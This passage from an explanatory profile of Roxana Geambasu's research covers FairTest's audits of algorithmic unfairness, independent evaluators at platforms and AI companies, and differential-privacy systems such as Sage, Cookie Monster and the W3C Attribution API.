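Here o is an output, s is a value of the protected attribute, and the sum covers every combination of the two. The result is zero if knowing a person's income, say, doesn't help predict the price they get. FairTest then checks the subgroups on the rest of the data, much as Sunlight does, and lists those that pass and show a stronger effect than the larger groups that contain them.

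The researchers tried this on a simulation of the Staples scheme, with nearly a million artificial customers based on census data. The table shows the share of customers in each income group, below and above $50,000, who paid the higher price.

| Group | Under $50,000 | $50,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6% | 6% |
| White people in California | 8% | 4% |
| Black men in New York | 4% | 1% |

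A nationwide check would have found almost nothing. FairTest sorts groups by the low end of each estimate's margin of error, so it ranks the Californians first even though the New York gap is proportionally larger. The New York estimate was less certain because that group had only 2,198 people in the test data, compared with 23,532 in the Californian group.

Explanatory attributes can prevent false alarms. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than men to its graduate programmes, but when the researchers used FairTest to compare applicants within each department, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Explanatory attributes can also hide a real problem. In the Staples simulation, the price depends only on distance from a rival's store. If a developer entered that distance as an explanatory attribute, the price gap between income groups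 would disappear, and the statistics would be correct. Tramèr and colleagues leave the choice of acceptable explanations to "context and policy".

### The health prediction

One FairTest result concerned a program, based on a winning entry in a 2012 competition, that predicts how often patients will go to hospital. Geambasu's slides list its error as 15 percent overall and "as high as 45%" for elderly patients. An insurer that used the program could set the wrong premium for older people far more often than for younger ones.

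The 2015 paper instead measures error on a logarithmic scale, and the average error was 0.42. Error rose with age across all patients, but the effect was strongest among those who had previously needed urgent care. In that subgroup, the average error was 1.07 for patients aged 61 to 99 and 0.33 for younger ones. For a patient who makes two hospital visits, an error of 1.07 means a prediction of nearly eight visits or almost none, while an error of 0.33 means a prediction of about three visits or one. The test data included only 91 patients from this subgroup, so the size of the gap is much less certain than its existence.

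The researchers then looked for a cause and found that older patients' visits were harder to predict. Among high-confidence predictions, the link between age and error almost vanished. They suggested that an insurer might adjust premiums automatically only for patients with such predictions, about half of the total. This would protect many older people from inaccurate predictions, but the insurer would still have to decide what to charge everyone else. They also recommended testing any such fix for unfair effects of its own.

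### What developer testing cannot replace

Tramèr and colleagues designed FairTest for "honest developers" and did not try to detect unfairness that a company deliberately conceals. The developer chooses the data, the protected attributes and the acceptable explanations. FairTest cannot repair the problems it finds. It reports them to the developer, whose employer has no obligation to publish the report or act on it.

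Outside auditors are more independent than developers but lack their data. An auditor who tested the Staples site with invented rich and poor customers would have found no difference in price unless she knew to give the poor ones realistic addresses. The paper briefly mentions a way to combine independence with access to data, in which a trusted auditor such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, collects protected attributes from users and runs FairTest on the developers' behalf. With access to Google's records, such an auditor could also investigate the coaching ad further. If she entered rival advertisers' bids as an explanatory attribute and the gender gap disappeared, outbidding would become the leading explanation.

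### Auditors at platforms and AI companies

Two current arrangements resemble what Geambasu suggested in 2015. The comparison is not hers, and her workshop remarks concerned the web, not AI companies.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo an independent audit every year. As in finance, the platform chooses and pays the auditor. The law limits this conflict of interest by barring fees that depend on the result and excluding firms that have recently sold the platform related services. It also gives auditors a right to the data they need. Auditors check whether the platform complies with the Act, which is clear about some duties, such as keeping an ad archive, but vague about others, such as reducing "systemic risks" to fundamental rights. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal platform data through national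 regulators, which is close to what Datta asked for at PrivacyCon. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

AI companies have given outside evaluators more access, but voluntarily. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can remove confidential information from them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to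 take much of the reasoning on trust. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in "Our first phase of embedded assessments", and it too can redact confidential material.

Paying for evaluation is as awkward as Gunter feared. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture, already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, to evaluate its models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic would prefer a shared fund or government to pay, neither of which is available yet. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it.

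Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted. The last objection weakens the comparison most, because a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. METR's power to publish still matters, since an evaluator who leaves can say why, but METR has no legal power to make Anthropic correct the faults it finds.

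## Privacy limits built into machine learning platforms and browsers

Since about 2019, Geambasu has worked mainly on software that limits how much a company's models and statistics can reveal about the people in its data. This prevents one kind of misuse, whereas auditors look for misuse after it has happened, and someone else has to make the company stop.

### A double standard for data

Mathias Lécuyer, whose doctorate Geambasu supervised, argued for this work in slides about Sage, a platform for training machine learning models that the two built with three colleagues. On the slides, Lécuyer and colleagues write that machine learning introduces a "dangerous double standard" in data protection. In their example, a messaging app's code checks every request for a message so that nobody can read a stranger's conversations. But the company also trains auto-complete, recommendation and ad targeting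 models on everyone's messages, without a comparable check on what those models reveal. In the Sage paper, they add that companies copy models onto users' phones and sometimes share them between teams more freely than the data itself.

A model usually reveals far less than the messages, so protecting it less strictly isn't wrong in itself. But a company doesn't know how much less the model reveals unless it measures the leakage. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a result, provides a measure.

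Geambasu made larger claims for differential privacy in *Security and Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning with Differential Privacy*, a talk she gave about a dozen times in 2019. In the abstract, she presents the theory as a foundation for privacy, security, stability and transparency. Her evidence is Sage, which supports the claim about privacy, and PixelDP, which supports those about security and stability. PixelDP applies the same mathematics to a model's input, such as the pixels of an image, and can guarantee that sufficiently small changes to the input will not alter the model's answer. The case for transparency is weaker, because neither system helps an outsider see which data a service has used, which is what Geambasu meant by transparency in 2014. In the abstract, she objects to a different problem, decisions that are "hard to understand".

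### How Sage shares out a budget

Companies train many models on the same data, and the privacy losses add up even if each model is differentially private. Sage therefore limits the total privacy loss from all the models a company will ever release from a stream of data. It splits the stream into blocks, such as one for each day, and counts each model's privacy loss only against the blocks it trains on. When a block reaches the limit, Sage prevents any more models from training on it.

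Suppose the limit is 1 and each model uses 0.25 of it, ignoring the small allowance δ. A company trains models A to D between Monday and Wednesday and model E on Thursday.

| | Monday's data | Tuesday's data | Wednesday's data | Thursday's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.25 | | | |
| Model B | 0.25 | 0.25 | | |
| Model C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | |
| Model D | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | |
| Model E | retired | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
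| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Sage retires only Monday's block, so the company can still train on Thursday's new data. Under the usual accounting, models A to D would have used up the budget for the whole stream, and the company could never train on it again. Lécuyer and colleagues proved that the privacy loss for the stream is no greater than the loss for its most heavily used block. Roughly, this is because a single message sits in only one block, so only the models that used that block can reveal it. The proof also allows for models influencing later data, for example when people click on what a recommender suggests.

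New data brings new privacy budget, but the company still has to ration it. If it retrains one model every week on the past four weeks of data, it uses each block four times, which exactly fits the limit. Daily retraining would use each block 28 times and use 7 units of its budget, so the company would have to cut each run's budget to about 0.036 and accept much more noise. Sage starts each model on a small budget and doubles either the budget or the amount of data until the model passes a quality test. In later papers (2021 and 2025), Geambasu's group studied how to schedule a scarce budget among competing models, much as an operating system schedules processor time.

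The limit of 1 protects a single event, such as a message or a click, rather than a person. Someone who sends one message a day for a year has data in 365 blocks, so the limit on the privacy loss for all those messages together is 365, which is effectively no protection. Lécuyer and colleagues acknowledge that protecting whole users is "more meaningful", but they consider it much harder to sustain and judge event-level protection practical enough for big companies. Sage could instead put all of one user's data in a single block, but then only new users would add to the privacy budget, not new messages from existing users.

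Sage's designers also trust the company: they assume that the platform's code is correct and that authorised developers behave. The adversaries are people who later get hold of a model or its predictions, including hackers and oppressive governments. In *Protection and the Control of Information Leakage*, an abstract for a talk at Stanford, Geambasu writes that Sage lets "platform administrators" control the leakage. She doesn't mention users or regulators. In this respect Sage is closer to CleanOS than to XRay.

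### Moving the budget to the browser

*Cookie Monster* (Tholoniat, Kostopoulou and colleagues, 2024), which Geambasu co-wrote, describes a system for ad attribution, which means measuring which ads preceded a purchase or other action. The system gives the privacy budget to the user's browser.

If a woman sees a shoe ad on a news site and buys the shoes a few days later on the shop's site, an ad company can link the two visits with a third-party cookie, a small file that lets it recognise her browser on both sites. It can use the same cookie to follow her elsewhere. With Cookie Monster, the news site instead asks her browser to save the ad. When she buys the shoes, the shop requests a report from the browser and specifies how much of the shop's privacy budget to use. The browser searches its saved ads, which it groups by periods such as weeks, and checks that the shop has enough budget left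 for each week the report would draw on.

The browser then creates a report crediting the ad, encrypts it and sends it to the shop, which can't read it. If the woman had seen no ad, or the shop had run out of budget, the shop would receive an empty report that looked the same. The shop sends a batch of reports from many customers to an aggregation service, which adds them up, adds noise and returns only the totals.

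Most people's browsers hold no data relevant to most measurements, and Cookie Monster uses this fact to conserve their privacy budgets. Suppose a shop requests a report at ε = 0.2 on a $75 purchase, having set $150 as the largest purchase it will count. The browser deducts at most 0.2 × 75/150 = 0.1 from the budget for each week in which it saved a relevant ad, and nothing for the other weeks. Ordinary differential privacy would deduct from everyone's budget for every query. Because Cookie Monster's deductions depend on which ads the browser saved, a shop that could see the remaining budget could work out whether the user had seen its ads. The browser therefore has to hide the budget from websites, but it can show it to the user. Geambasu's group built a Chrome dashboard that lists how much privacy the user has lost to each site.

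Tholoniat and colleagues found that Cookie Monster answered queries 1.16 to 2.88 times as accurately as a version of Google's existing system adjusted to give comparable protection. They also report that a rival design from Meta and Mozilla, which keeps its privacy budgets on central servers, used them up very early.

Cookie Monster protects everything a browser saves in a period, which is an improvement on Sage's protection of single events, but it doesn't protect a person across devices and periods as a whole. Someone with a phone and a laptop has two budgets for each site, and both reset every period. With a weekly budget of 0.5, one site's allowance on one device would add up to 26 over a year.

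### A flaw in the proof

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for browsers, adopted this design as the basis of a planned standard called the Attribution API. Geambasu's group then found that the guarantee for each site was wrong. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Caulfield and colleagues, 2025) shows two ways a site can learn more than its own budget allows, even if no sites conspire.

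Information can pass between sites in two ways. The first is through ads. If a shoe shop uses its measurements to improve its ads, some people buy shoes who would otherwise have bought hats. The hat shop's data then reflects what the shoe shop learned, but the browser counted the privacy loss only against the shoe shop. The second is through any limit that several sites share. If heavy use by some sites exhausts the limit, other sites start to receive empty reports, which reveal something about the activity that exhausted it. In the worst case, the excess privacy loss grows in proportion to the number of sites.

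Earlier proofs did not account for this because they treated each site in isolation or assumed that the data did not change. Tholoniat and colleagues count their own Cookie Monster proof among them. The mathematics was correct under those assumptions, but they do not hold on the web.

Their remedy is a global budget covering all sites together, but an attacker could exhaust it because anyone can register a website. In the paper's worked example, each site may use 0.5 and all sites together 4, so a malicious page could use up a visitor's global budget in one visit by sending her through eight fake shops. Honest shops would then get empty reports. Big Bird limits how much of the global budget any one site's ads or purchases can use, and how many new sites can take part after a single click, so an attacker needs many real clicks as well as many web addresses.

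W3C adopted the Big Bird algorithm and recorded the flaw in its draft standard, *Attribution Level 1* (2026). The researchers recommend the global budget as the sound foundation for privacy, but the draft treats it as a fallback because it has to be so large that it gives no meaningful protection alone. The limits for individual sites remain the primary guarantee, although W3C accepts that the assumptions behind them cannot hold in practice. In the example, the site limit of 0.5 would let any result become at most 1.65 times as likely if those assumptions held. The global limit of 4 is sound but allows a factor of about 55.

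### The call to action

In 2024, Geambasu gave a talk addressed to other researchers, *Privacy in Web Advertising*, at universities and Google. She argues in the abstract that the lack of accurate private alternatives makes it hard to get major companies to commit to turning off tracking. If researchers don't help and reform fails, she writes, "the responsibility will lie with us as much as with the industry".

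Events since then have weakened this argument. *Cookie Monster* opens with the "impending removal" of third-party cookies from major browsers. Safari and Firefox had already blocked them, but Google decided to keep its existing approach in Chrome. Lin (2025), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, cites that decision when announcing a plan to remove Chrome's older attribution system. An advertiser whose cookies still work has little reason to accept noisy totals and a privacy budget. Researchers could fairly share the blame if no good alternative existed, but Google alone decides what Chrome blocks. Geambasu's 2015 proposal to legalise data exchange faced a similar difficulty.

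W3C published a first public draft of the standard in 2025 and had opened it to wide review by July 2026. The latest draft is dated 10 September 2026, and W3C has yet to endorse it. Browser support is less advanced. *Intent to Prototype* (Chromestatus, 2025) announced that Chrome would build a prototype but gave no release date. According to Mozilla's *Privacy-Preserving Attribution*, Firefox included an earlier experiment that Mozilla never activated and later removed, because it had come too late to inform the standard. Geambasu's group has built Big Bird into Firefox's newer prototype, but no browser appears to have switched the API on for the public.

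She seems to want to extend the idea to operating systems. In 2025 she gave a seminar at Google called "Redefining Privacy: From W3C Standards to OS-Level Private Aggregation APIs". The title suggests that operating systems would give apps the kind of protected totals that browsers would give websites.

### Working with the companies

Geambasu does this work with close ties to the industry. Her 2025 CV lists her as a visiting researcher at Google from February to December 2021 and as a "contingent worker" (someone outside the regular staff) at Meta since January 2024. She is also the sole recipient of a $126,000 gift from Meta for 2025 to 2026, for "Privacy-preserving Web Advertising Standardization Efforts". Meta earns most of its money from advertising and helps write the standard. The Big Bird paper discloses her Meta affiliation on its first page. The first page of Cookie Monster, published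 while she held the Meta post, and the abstract of her 2024 talk list only Columbia, though both make clear that the work involved Meta.

The argument for these ties is that they brought clearer results than the Gmail study did. W3C credits the Cookie Monster researchers with the privacy architecture of its draft. Big Bird is also good evidence that Geambasu can criticise a project her funder supports. It calls the standard's central guarantee "fundamentally unsound", and two of its authors, from Meta and Mozilla, edit that standard.

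However, engineers can fix that fault while keeping the API. It is harder to know what would happen if she concluded that browsers shouldn't measure ads at all. All six editors listed in W3C's *WG New Spec* (2026) work for Google, Mozilla or Meta, and they all start from the premise that advertisers need measurement. The draft concedes that any benefits to users are indirect, mainly through better-funded free websites. It argues for including everyone by default, and requires only that browsers let people turn the API off without websites being able to tell.

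Other critics worry more about competition than privacy. In *When Meta, Google, and Apple agree on "privacy," watch your wallet*, Toohey (2026) reports the consultant Don Marti's view that the standard benefits Big Tech. James Rosewell of the pressure group Movement for an Open Web argues in Digiday's *W3C Attribution API prompts debate over the future of web measurement* that it could give browser companies too much influence over how everyone else measures ads. Another consultant, Scott Messer, thinks it "might be a stretch" to say that the proposal mainly serves the largest platforms. Aram Zucker-Scharff of the Washington Post, who co-chairs the working group, points out that the group does everything in public. Critics can therefore object, but a small publisher can't spare engineers for years of meetings as Google can.

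Privacy budgets also don't prevent the hidden discrimination that concerned Geambasu in 2014. The Attribution API lets advertisers measure which ads work but doesn't restrict whom they target. A planned extension would let ad companies use the measurements to train models that decide where to place ads. Such a model could learn to show good job offers mostly to men without exceeding anyone's privacy budget.

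### What the guarantee gives an outsider

Sage limits what a model reveals about its training data, but not how a company uses the model. The insurer that charges more to people who arrive through an ad about illness could train its pricing model on Sage and still use a new customer's click on that ad to raise his premium.

Differential privacy can make some unfairness worse. Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues found in 2019 that private training reduced accuracy most for groups with few examples in the data, because the noise obscures rare patterns first. A company that installed Sage would therefore have a new reason to run FairTest.

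Even as a promise about leakage, the guarantee means little until someone checks it. An outsider would need to know the value of ε, whether it covers an event or a person, how often the budget renews, and whether the company trains other models on the same data without going through Sage. Researchers can't learn these things from shadow accounts. They can attack a released model to see whether it reveals its training data, and in 2023 Geambasu co-wrote a paper on attacks against models that a company repeatedly updates. Such an attack can prove that a model leaks too much, but it may also fail only because the attacker wasn't clever enough.

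Geambasu and 23 others from universities and industry co-wrote a broader article on this problem, "Advancing Differential Privacy", published in the Harvard Data Science Review in 2024. It treats attacks and auditing as part of real-world deployment, along with better infrastructure, less loss of accuracy and clearer explanations for people outside the field. Because it has so many authors, the article is better evidence of what the field agreed on than of her own priorities.

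The browser design is easier to check than Sage because much of Chrome's code and all of Firefox's is open to inspection. Digiday reports that supporters say privacy experts can audit the API. But part of the system, the aggregation services, runs outside the browser. In the current draft, two independent operators run each service together, and individual reports stay secret as long as at least one of them is honest. Browser makers decide which services to trust, and W3C leaves any programme for approving them outside the standard. Users can turn the API off, but they can't check for themselves that the two operators are independent.
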